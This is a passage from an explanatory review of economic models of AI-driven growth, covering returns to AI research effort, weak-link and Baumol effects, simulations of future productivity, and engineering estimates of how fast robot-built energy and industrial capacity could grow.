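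Growth accelerates if λ + φ is more than 1, or equivalently if r = λ / (1 − φ) is more than 1. Here r, the *returns to research effort*, is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the tenfold example r was one-third. With λ = 1, AI researchers in such a field would take four times as long for each doubling of efficiency as for the one before. If r were instead 1.2, each doubling would take 11 per cent less time than the last, and the equation implies that infinitely many doublings would happen within about nine times the length of the first.

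Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

Researchers get such estimates by comparing how fast algorithms improved in the past with how fast the inputs to research grew. That method is weak here because AI companies were also buying far more computers during those years, and engineers may have needed them to test new ideas. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing as the largest training runs grow. But they leave the question open because small experiments already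 predict some results of large ones.

The other weakness concerns λ. A sudden increase in AI researchers means more work in parallel, and Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this could delay an explosion. The equation supports this, since two fields with the same r can have very different timetables if their λ differs. If r is still 1.2 but λ is 0.5 instead of 1, growth still accelerates, but each doubling takes only about 6 per cent less time than the last, and the singularity comes after about 18 times the length of the first doubling instead of nine.

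### Efficiency and capability

In all these software models, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds this implausible, since it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks. For acceleration to last, each must give a return above one.

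For efficiency research to speed itself up, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double the work that AI systems do on the same computers. Efficiency gains act like population growth, because the same computers can then run more AI researchers. If the return is below one, meaning that doubling the effort less than doubles the work, each round of research adds too few AI researchers to maintain the pace in the next round, and progress slows.

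The condition on capability concerns the tasks that people still have to do. These tasks are weak links, so they cap the pace of research even if AI labour is unlimited. The condition requires each doubling of research effort to more than double that cap. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, AI can do this by halving the share of tasks that people do. Half as many tasks are then slow, and each has twice as many people working on it, so the cap rises fourfold.

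Neither return can make up for a shortfall in the other. If only efficiency improves fast enough, AI systems finish their own tasks quickly, but the tasks that people still do hold up the work. If only capability improves fast enough, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks with no more AI labour than before.

Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency at 1.07, because efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the research staff of AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The estimate for capability, 3.45, is based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by the time they take a skilled person, and on how human completion times vary across 96 software and research tasks. These figures imply that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI can take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. This extrapolates a long way from 96 tasks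 and assumes that length is the only thing that makes a task hard for AI.

Both returns are above one, but the uncertainty is large, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew random values for the inputs 200,000 times from the ranges that published studies suggest, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not a 49 per cent probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the chosen ranges and on the model being right. The model also leaves out computing for experiments. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the draws.

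### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They measure AI capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On past trends, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that each doubling of research effort has doubled efficiency, which makes r equal to 1. Under that assumption, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

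Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point gained by AI models raises engineers' productivity by about 9 per cent. Anthropic's engineers reported in spring 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, and a fourfold increase spread evenly over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the benefit, which would make the true figure lower. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the researchers expect that recent points have raised productivity more than early ones.

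This does not contradict the estimates of r above 1, which describe what would happen after full automation, when a loop that is too weak today could be strong enough. But a firm answer is hard to give because the values of r are so close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, Tadepalli gives 1.07, and an earlier study of computer chess, which Tadepalli cites, found 0.83. After full automation, progress fizzles out if r is 0.83 and keeps accelerating if r is 1.07, and the data aren't good enough to distinguish these values reliably.

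Even a real acceleration might be brief or narrow. If AI helps improve only some of the essential steps in training an AI system, the other steps limit progress and the acceleration fades. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI could plausibly get much better at problems with quickly checkable answers, such as optimising code, without improving as much at the other work the economy needs. AI research would then accelerate, but the rest of the economy might not.

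Firms also need a reason to pay for the research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents a model in which AI makes it easier for a firm to combine ideas from distant fields, but also helps its competitors do so, and they replace each invention sooner. Beyond some level of automation, firms may prefer small, safe improvements to radical ones, and the growth of knowledge can rise and then fall as automation increases.

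### Conditions, not dates

The models are most useful for showing what would have to be true. In them, full automation of research is not enough if r is too low, and it is not always necessary. They also show which measurements matter most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

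These equations are much less reliable for predicting when anything would happen. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that hardly anyone who uses them expects capability to become infinite. A singularity marks a date by which the equation must have stopped describing the world, because some limit it leaves out has taken over. The six years in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues are best read this way.

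Whether a singularity occurs depends partly on the form of the equation. Economists usually make the rate of discovery proportional to a power of A, and any power above 1 produces a singularity. Ord shows that if the rate is instead proportional to A × log A, growth is still faster than exponential, but A is finite at every date. The two forms would be hard to tell apart in past data because log A changes so slowly.

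The equations also assume that each improvement feeds into research immediately. In practice, people or AIs have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its model. In that model, progress amplifies itself once the gain from the loop of AI improving AI exceeds the rate at which research gets harder. Ord calls the time taken by each round of the loop the *generation time*, and proves that a singularity is impossible unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

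Training runs can now take three months or more. Suppose each generation of AI systems continued to take three months, but the improvements grew from twofold to fourfold to eightfold, doubling each time. AI systems would be about a thousand times more capable after one year and about 70 billion times more capable after two. Their capability would never become infinite at a finite date, so this would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but few people would notice the difference.

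Ord adds that most of these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence, because A measures how efficiently an AI of a given ability runs. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since developers could also make the AI smarter. The lower bound holds only if nothing outside the equations slows the work, and the equations leave out a great deal, including electricity. The models assume that output spent on more AI researchers also provides the power to run them, as fast as the loop requires.

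## Growth theory: how the slowest tasks hold back the rest

However fast AI improves, it directly speeds up only the tasks it can do, and research and production also depend on tasks it can't do. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer modeled production in which failure at one task can ruin the whole product, even if every other task is done perfectly. He named the model after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In later models, a slow task limits output without ruining it. Economists use these later models to calculate how much people would gain if some tasks became infinitely productive while the others stayed as they are.

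### A laboratory with infinitely clever machines

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) turns Amodei's question about the marginal returns to intelligence into a calculation. He considers a laboratory, a firm or a whole field that spends a fixed budget on a long list of research tasks. People can do all of the tasks, and machines can do some. He counts microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings as machines, along with AI. The laboratory gives a task to a machine whenever that costs less than paying a person for the same result.

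He takes the idea production function and replaces the number of researchers with an average of the laboratory's output on all its tasks. A number θ (theta) sets the kind of average: 1 gives the simple average and −1 the harmonic mean. It is the elasticity of substitution in another form:

σ = 1 / (1 − θ)

So θ = −1 means σ = 0.5. The effect of AI depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and σ.

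Suppose that machines get better at the tasks they already do. If the improvement is small, its effect depends only on their cost share, s. Official figures for the United States and other rich countries suggest that about two-thirds of research spending goes on pay, which leaves about a third for everything else. Larger improvements bring diminishing gains. With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, machines that are ten times better speed up progress 1.68 times, and machines that are a hundred times better speed it up 2.04 times. Infinitely good machines reach the ceiling:

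speed-up = (1 / (1 − s))^(1/(1−σ)) = 1.5² = 2.25

Even this figure is too high for AI alone, because telescopes and centrifuges wouldn't become infinitely good even if AI did. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, its share of the budget is a sixth, and the ceiling falls to 1.2², or 1.44.

A lasting speed-up of 1.44 times would still matter a great deal. It would raise productivity growth from 1.8 per cent a year, which Jones gives as the long-run average, to about 2.6 per cent. Over 150 years, living standards would then rise nearly fifty-fold instead of about fifteen-fold. But Jones's multiples describe the immediate effect, and the speed-up fades if ideas get harder to find, as he thinks the evidence suggests for the economy as a whole.

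AI makes a much bigger difference when it takes over tasks from people. If infinitely good AI took over a quarter of the human research tasks, the ceiling would rise from 2.25 to 4. If it took over 90 per cent, the ceiling would be 225. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster, which is roughly how much growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. With σ = 0.5, AI can't achieve that, however intelligent it is, until it can do about half of the tasks people now do. If it can do 60 per cent of them, machines have to become about 100 times more productive to reach that speed, and if it can do 80 per cent, only about ten times.

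Machines could also take over more tasks without improving. Suppose they do half the tasks and account for a third of total spending, which makes them about four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over the other half and were equally cost-effective there, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If they were no more cost-effective than people, taking over those tasks would not speed up progress.

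Very intelligent AI could therefore speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking, but the gain could be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

Jones adds that fields can hold each other back. Suppose the economy has two equal halves with σ = 0.5 between them, and AI raises productivity growth to 20 per cent a year in one half while the other continues at 2 per cent. Overall growth starts at 11 per cent. But the fast half's products keep getting cheaper, so people spend a shrinking share of their income on them. After 20 years, that share has fallen to about a sixth, and overall growth has fallen to about 5 per cent. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

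### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. (Charles Jones is the author of the 1995 equation for the production of ideas.) If a group of tasks with cost share s becomes infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

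Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, an infinite supply of software would raise output by 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they take to be half of what workers earn and so a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, this would raise output by just under 20 per cent.

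| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite productivity in a third of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The gain from software is small for any σ well below 1, but the gain from a third of the economy depends much more on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Charles Jones also gets a gain of 19 per cent in a later article, where cognitive work makes up half of all inputs instead of a third. With infinite productivity in half of the economy, the formula gives that gain if σ is 0.2 and a gain of 35 per cent if σ is 0.3.

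### Where the freed money goes

With s = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula multiplies output by 1.5, whereas Benjamin Jones gets 2.25 from the same values. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the money no longer needed for the automated tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's formula, the infinitely productive tasks no longer hold back the rest, but the people and machines that used to do them don't move to other work. In Benjamin Jones's model, the laboratory keeps its whole budget, so once the machine tasks cost almost nothing, it can spend the third of its money that went to them on the remaining tasks. Those tasks then receive 1.5 times as much as before, which multiplies output by a further 1.5, so output rises to 2.25 times its original level (1.5 × 1.5).

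The choice matters more as AI takes over more of the work. The table gives the ceilings for a laboratory with σ = 0.5 that initially spends a third of its budget on machines, which then become infinitely productive.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Ceiling if the freed money stays unused | Ceiling if it moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 2.25 times |
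| 25% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 3 times | 9 times |
| 75% | 6 times | 36 times |
| 90% | 15 times | 225 times |

In the last row, the tasks that people still do originally took a fifteenth of the budget. To reach 225, the laboratory has to spend its whole budget on them and assign 15 times as many people to them as before. One laboratory might be able to hire that many at the usual wage, but a whole field could do so only if the researchers AI had replaced were as good at the remaining tasks as the people already doing them. If the remaining tasks are surgery on mice, a statistician would need years of training.

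If everyone who now does cognitive work could switch to other tasks without any loss of skill, infinite productivity in a third of the economy would raise output by 78 per cent at σ = 0.3. If they stayed in their current tasks, the gain would be 19 per cent. It would probably start near 19 per cent and rise towards 78 per cent as people retrained and firms bought different equipment.

### Simulations of the next few decades

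In practice, the set of automated tasks would keep growing. Jones and Tonetti simulate this with a loop in which new ideas let machines take over more tasks, and the resulting increase in output pays for more research. Workers in the simulation move to the tasks that remain.

Jones and Tonetti fitted the model to American economic history since 1950. For each industry, they asked ChatGPT to list tasks the industry has always needed and to estimate what share of those tasks machines did at various dates. For private business as a whole, the estimates rise from a third in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023. They combined these estimates with official data on output and wages to infer how fast machines and people improved at their own tasks, and found that machines improved faster, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

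They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950 while the existing machines kept improving. At least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost. On their account, better machines did little for growth unless firms also used them for more tasks, because the tasks not yet automated were weak links that limited the gains from the rest.

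One simulation assumes that the historical pattern continues. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been with constant growth. The other assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and the equations reach a singularity, with infinite income, around 2060.

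If a small share of tasks always requires people, growth in both simulations first accelerates and later falls towards the rate at which people get better at their work, so income never becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at 0.5 per cent a year, largely by introspection. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without such tasks look almost the same for 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures over that period which path the economy was on.

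These numbers have changed with each version. In a January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, people are 19 per cent richer in 2060. That figure is 13 per cent in the March version and 15 per cent in Charles Jones's slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (May 2026). In the slides' faster simulation, growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

The estimates have also changed on whether growth explodes, which happens in the model if a measure of the loop's strength is above 1. For the historical pattern, this measure was above 1 in the January estimates but is 0.95 in the March estimates. At 0.95, growth would slowly approach 19 per cent a year and stay there. In the faster simulation, the measure is about 2.

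The loop's strength depends on how fast machines have taken over tasks, which ChatGPT estimated. According to the January draft, this was the weakest part of the analysis. If the true rate of automation were half the estimate, the lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people would drop from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. The dates in the simulations therefore deserve little weight. The slow start is more reliable, because it follows from σ being well below 1. In the published abstract, Charles Jones writes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over "the vast majority of the weak links".

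### Physical work as the weak link

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscience and AI researcher Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu suggest where the weak links are likely to be. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, even though they take a lot of thought. The intelligence sector could still be large, since 60 per cent of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

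In Kording and Marinescu's main scenario, the two sectors complement each other. AI might write much better teaching materials, for example, but pupils would still need a teacher and a classroom. If physical production stays fixed, output approaches a ceiling as the amount of AI grows. Kording and Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. Workers whom AI replaces move into physical jobs. Wages rise at first because the economy produces more, then fall because so many people are competing for those jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months, however, wages rise throughout the transition and then level off.

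The results change if the sectors can replace each other, as they would if a virtual tutor were as good as a school. Output then has no ceiling, and once AI does all the intelligence tasks, wages can keep rising as people add more AI. Kording and Marinescu conclude that economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because they make different assumptions about how easily the sectors can replace each other. Kording and Marinescu don't measure this directly. For their main scenario, they borrow an estimate of how easily machines replace labour in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to how easily software replaces a classroom.

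The ceiling also depends on physical production staying fixed. Altman's robots, which would mine minerals and build more robots, are supposed to make it grow. His claim therefore needs machines to take over physical work as well, which could take much longer. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, gives a numerical example based on the observation that walking and handling objects are harder for machines than logic. He assumes that physical work takes ten million times as much computing as thinking, and that the supply of computing grows by 22 per cent a year. On these assumptions, machines could do all the thinking after about 12 years, but all the physical work only after 92.

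The gap of 80 years depends almost entirely on those two assumptions. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink to about 23 years, and more efficient robot software would shorten it further. Bara also sets σ to 1, so people's physical work never caps output. With σ below 1, that work would cap output for as long as some essential physical task needed people.

### Evidence that σ is below 1

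Jones and Tonetti cite a review of research on how easily machines replace labour, which finds an average elasticity of substitution of 0.3, and two recent studies that estimate it at 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these figures. When wages rise, firms can use more machines for the tasks that machines already do and give machines tasks that people used to do. The published estimates include both responses, but σ in Jones and Tonetti's model includes only the first.

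Most such estimates come from modest changes in prices, which are a poor guide to what happens when something becomes abundant. Computing is more informative because its price has fallen so far. Conversable Economist notes that desktop computers have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but productivity has risen far less. If σ were above 1, people would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it got cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 per cent.

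This supports a σ below 1, but it also shows how far new uses can offset weak links. If σ were 0.5 and people had used computers only for the same tasks, a hundredfold fall in price would have cut the share to about a tenth of its original level. Computing became enormously cheaper, but the share fell by less than a third from its peak, evidently because people kept finding more for computers to do.

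The most direct estimate for research comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who compared the output of teams with different members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. θ was below 0 in every field, so σ was below 1, and σ was about 0.5 in the median field. However, the study measured how well strong team members make up for weak ones. Jones uses it as a guide to how well fast machines make up for slow tasks, but the two could differ.

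Jones also points out that a large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economists have not come to understand the economy millions of times faster. Someone still has to choose the question and find suitable data. The example makes it hard to believe that σ is far above 1 in economics, but it doesn't show whether σ is 0.5 or 0.8, which makes a large difference when the formula is applied to a third of the economy. Jones suggests measuring σ directly by splitting research projects into tasks and experimentally varying how well people or machines do each one.

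### What the critics dispute

Most of the critics accept that weak links exist but doubt that they will last. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to Jones and Tonetti's January draft, Coey (2026) points out that their model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at every task. In reality, companies would aim their research at the tasks holding them back.

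Their incentive to do so would grow as automation spread. In the laboratory where AI has taken over 90 per cent of human tasks, the remaining tasks originally took a fifteenth of the budget, so doing them 1 per cent better would have sped up progress by about 0.07 per cent. After automation, the same improvement speeds up progress by 1 per cent, so it is 15 times as valuable. But a strong incentive doesn't guarantee success. Teaching and nursing account for a lot of spending, yet their productivity has grown slowly.

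Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti treat AI research like any other research, so their model can't represent AI that improves itself. He thinks AI could also change the parameters of the idea production function by helping scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments. He suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce. These are reasons to expect faster growth than in the slower simulation, but Coey doesn't estimate how much faster, and he admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

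The blog Bayesian Investor makes a related complaint about the data, which end between 2017 and 2023 depending on the industry. Historically, machines have taken over about 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. That rate comes from decades of machines built for particular jobs, and AI that can learn many kinds of work might take over tasks much faster. If it did, s would rise, and today's cost shares would be a poor guide. By Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ = 0.3, infinite productivity in tasks that account for 95 per cent of costs would multiply output by only 3.6. At 99 per cent the multiple is 7.2, and at 100 per cent it has no limit. If everyone could move to the remaining tasks without any loss of skill, the first two figures would be 72 and about 720.

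Even a low σ allows very large gains if machines take over nearly everything, and the dispute is largely about how soon they could. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human at general physical work by around 2030 and argues that σ between human and machine tasks will then stop mattering. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once no essential task needs people. But they think people will probably still be doing some jobs for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or looking after a confused patient with dementia overnight. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will be better at whichever of these tasks growth requires. Neither side has measured how fast robots are learning such work.

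Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* argues that growth could become very fast even before automation is complete, because people can add AI workers much faster than the human population grows. A ceiling on output doesn't rule this out. If output rose 2.25-fold within three years and then stopped, it would grow by 31 per cent a year until then, just above the 30 per cent threshold that forecasters often use for explosive growth. Growth on the way to even a low ceiling could therefore be fast or slow, depending on how quickly people could install the machines.

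Full automation would remove only the weak links that consist of human labour. In Jones and Tonetti's model, output then depends on machines alone. The model leaves out electricity, as the models of AI research do, and also land and ores. Any of these could become the next weak link. Bayesian Investor expects growth after 2030 to run into such limits, including energy. The severity of the energy limit would depend on how fast machines could build power plants and solar panels, and how much of the resulting power they would need to build more.

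## Engineering calculations: how fast energy supply could grow with machine labour

It takes energy to build a power plant or a solar panel, and the *energy payback time* is how long the finished system needs to produce that much energy. A plant that takes 5,000 megawatt-hours to build and produces 10,000 a year has a payback time of six months. If people use all the energy from their plants to build more plants, a payback time of T years sets a limit on growth:

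growth rate ≤ 1 / T per year

With T = 1, the limit on growth is 1 per year. New plants help build the next ones as soon as they start up, so energy supply doubles every 0.69 years, or about eight months. If half the energy goes to homes and offices instead, doubling takes twice as long. An economy can grow faster than its energy supply only by producing more with each unit of energy.

The researcher Carl Shulman says published estimates of the energy payback time for the best thin-film solar panels in sunny deserts are about two-thirds of a year (80,000 Hours podcast, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*). That would allow energy supply to double in five or six months. But he points out that fast growth lengthens the payback time. The usual estimates spread the energy used to build a panel factory over five or ten years of panel production. Anyone who wants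 to double production next year has to build the factories now, and uses all that energy before most of the panels exist.

### Growth with existing technology

Power plants also need steel, copper and machinery, and the industries that make these need one another's products. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates how fast these industries could grow together if robots and computers did all the work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost.) Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's *input-output tables*, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project American steel requirements for 1950, and was right to within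 a couple of percentage points.

The tables, together with data on each industry's buildings and equipment, can be used to calculate the fastest possible growth if people reinvest all output. Suppose that building a steel mill takes 10 per cent of an existing mill's yearly output and 40 per cent of a machine factory's, while building a machine factory takes 40 per cent of the mill's output and 10 per cent of the factory's. Counting steel alone, a mill makes enough for another mill in a tenth of a year, which would allow a growth rate of 10 a year. But building one of each takes half a year's output of both steel and machinery, so the pair can grow at a rate of only 2 a year.

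The same thing happens in the real tables. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of any industry, at about 40 days, which on its own would allow a rate of 9 a year. For the whole economy the maximum is 1.15 a year. That figure assumes that robots replace all workers, that factories run day and night except for maintenance, and that firms stop building offices and other things that only human workers need. It also assumes that people consume nothing and that technology stays as it was in 2017.

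| Assumptions | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots replace workers, factories run day and night | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| The same, without offices and other capital for human workers | 1.15 | 7 months |
| The same again, with all energy from today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |
| As in the second row, but with free energy | about 1.5 | 5.5 months |

The last row directly tests Altman's claim. Even if machines do all the thinking and physical work and energy is free, the economy needs at least about five and a half months to double, because it runs short of machine tools, steel and the other goods that make up a factory. Free energy raises the maximum growth rate by only 30 per cent. Growth would still be extraordinarily fast, though limited by the supply of machinery and steel.

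With today's solar panels, energy is clearly the input that limits growth. Electricity generation then has a payback time of 1.6 years, compared with about a month for making machine tools. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth, but *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the 2026 series of posts that gives Binder's full results, estimates that building even five times today's stock of buildings and equipment would take more oil than remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. An earlier solar calculation in the series included four hours of battery storage and gave a growth rate of 0.45. A reader objected that four hours was far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

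Several other assumptions make the results overstate actual growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a rate of 0.88 instead of 1.15 when it allows for the time it takes to build and start up factories, even if AI cuts construction times to the shortest on record and no one has to wait for permits. People would also want to consume some of what is produced, and Binder estimates that the economy would double every 20 months if they reinvested half of output.

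The cost of the robots matters too. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. In the detailed results in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to 18, though Binder writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Plausible estimates of how much computing it takes to match a human brain span a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase doesn't cover the worst case.

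Today's economy also couldn't start growing at these rates, because it produces too many services and too little machinery. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output instead of today's 1 per cent. Binder also modelled the transition, starting from the day AGI arrives. In the model, physical goods become more expensive at first because firms bid against one another for machines and construction workers. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. If AGI arrived in 2030, generation would therefore quadruple by about 2036. That would fit Altman's timetable, but the tables can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive.

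### The industrial explosion

*The AI Industrial Explosion* cites other estimates that the doubling time is about a year, including one from 2025 by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They use "industrial explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect this loop to start later and move more slowly than rapid progress in AI software.

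In the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching through their phones and giving advice as they work. They estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from better individual work, threefold from better-run firms, and another twofold as people who lose office jobs move into manual ones. In the next stage, robots take over the physical work, and their number doubles about once a year. In the last stage, very small machines copy themselves in days or weeks.

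The estimate of yearly doubling comes partly from a ratio. American manufacturers produce about half as much value each year as their buildings and equipment are worth, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they expect AI to run factories much better than people do. They also assume that people reinvest all output. If people kept reinvesting only about a fifth, as they do now, doubling would take about five times as long. Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because he helped to suggest the method to them.

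Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as people and machines learn from experience. In many industries, each halving of costs takes between one and ten doublings of cumulative production. If robots followed a similar pattern, they would become cheaper and so multiply faster. The pattern could plausibly hold for the first few doublings, but a forecast of doubling in days assumes it holds across a billionfold increase in the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar also note that fruit flies can double their numbers in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts this as proof that physical things can multiply that fast, but considers it weak evidence about machines, because fruit flies don't need chip factories to reproduce.

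### Solar panels that last a year

Binder's solar calculation asks how little energy it could take to build a complete solar power system, given known physics and decades of engineering progress, rather than assuming today's panels. Most of the material in a modern panel is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors, but durability is worth very little in an economy that doubles every few months. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that if the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine would be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all its working life.

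His panel is therefore a plastic film that has to last only one year. Robots roll it out on the ground and staple it down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light very well, do the work. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre of this film takes about 4.1 megajoules. In a sunny place it would receive 200 watts on average over day and night, convert a quarter of that into electricity, and lose a fifth of the electricity to dust, heat and wiring, which leaves 40 watts. The payback time of the film alone is

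4.1 million joules / 40 watts ≈ 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day.

Most of the energy goes into building the rest of the system. Cables and voltage converters raise the payback time to 1.7 days, and a 1,000-kilometre power line raises it to 12 days. Adding batteries reduces it to about ten days because the line can then carry a steady current. Without batteries, the line has to carry a surge of power at noon and nothing at night, so it needs about two and a half times as much metal to carry the same average current.

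Factories take energy to build too, and this is where fast growth is costly, as Shulman said. A cell for smelting aluminium takes as much energy to build as goes into 16 days of its output. Over a working life of a year or more, that adds little to the energy cost of each tonne. But if the system doubled every 13 days, the average cell would be only about 19 days old, and building the cells would add about 85 per cent to the energy cost of the aluminium. Adding up such costs for all 36 industrial processes involved gives an equation for the maximum growth rate per day, g:

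g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

The 10.4 is the payback time in days without the factories, and the 154g is the time the factories add, which rises with the growth rate. Solving for g gives 0.054, so the system doubles every 13 days. Including the time to build the factories lengthens this to 16 days. Across four versions of the system, with and without batteries and long power lines, the doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month, even if materials spend 12 days waiting or in transit at every step. In the 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman similarly guessed that energy supply could eventually double in a month.

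The design depends on several things that don't yet exist, including cheap robots in very large numbers. No company makes this kind of double-layer perovskite panel on a large scale, and a battery catalyst that has to last a year has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder had an AI model estimate the size of the factories and how long they would take to build. Without those estimates, assuming factories as expensive as today's and no construction delays, the system would still double in about a month.

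Materials would run short much later than energy. The table compares the amount of each material the system needs, in millions of tonnes, with known reserves (deposits worth mining today). The world now uses about 18 terawatts (TW) of energy, or 18 million megawatts.

| Material | Needed for 18 TW | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | at most 0.19 |
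| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 980 |

Caesium and iodine reserves would run out before the panels could supply 100 TW. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, at a higher price, and other panel designs should be able to do without caesium. Tin reserves would run out at nearly 500 TW and copper reserves at just over 1,000 TW. These figures are for a single set of panels, which lasts only a year. Supplying today's 18 TW would use up the caesium reserves in about three years and the iodine reserves in about four, so people would have to recycle nearly all of both or find substitutes.

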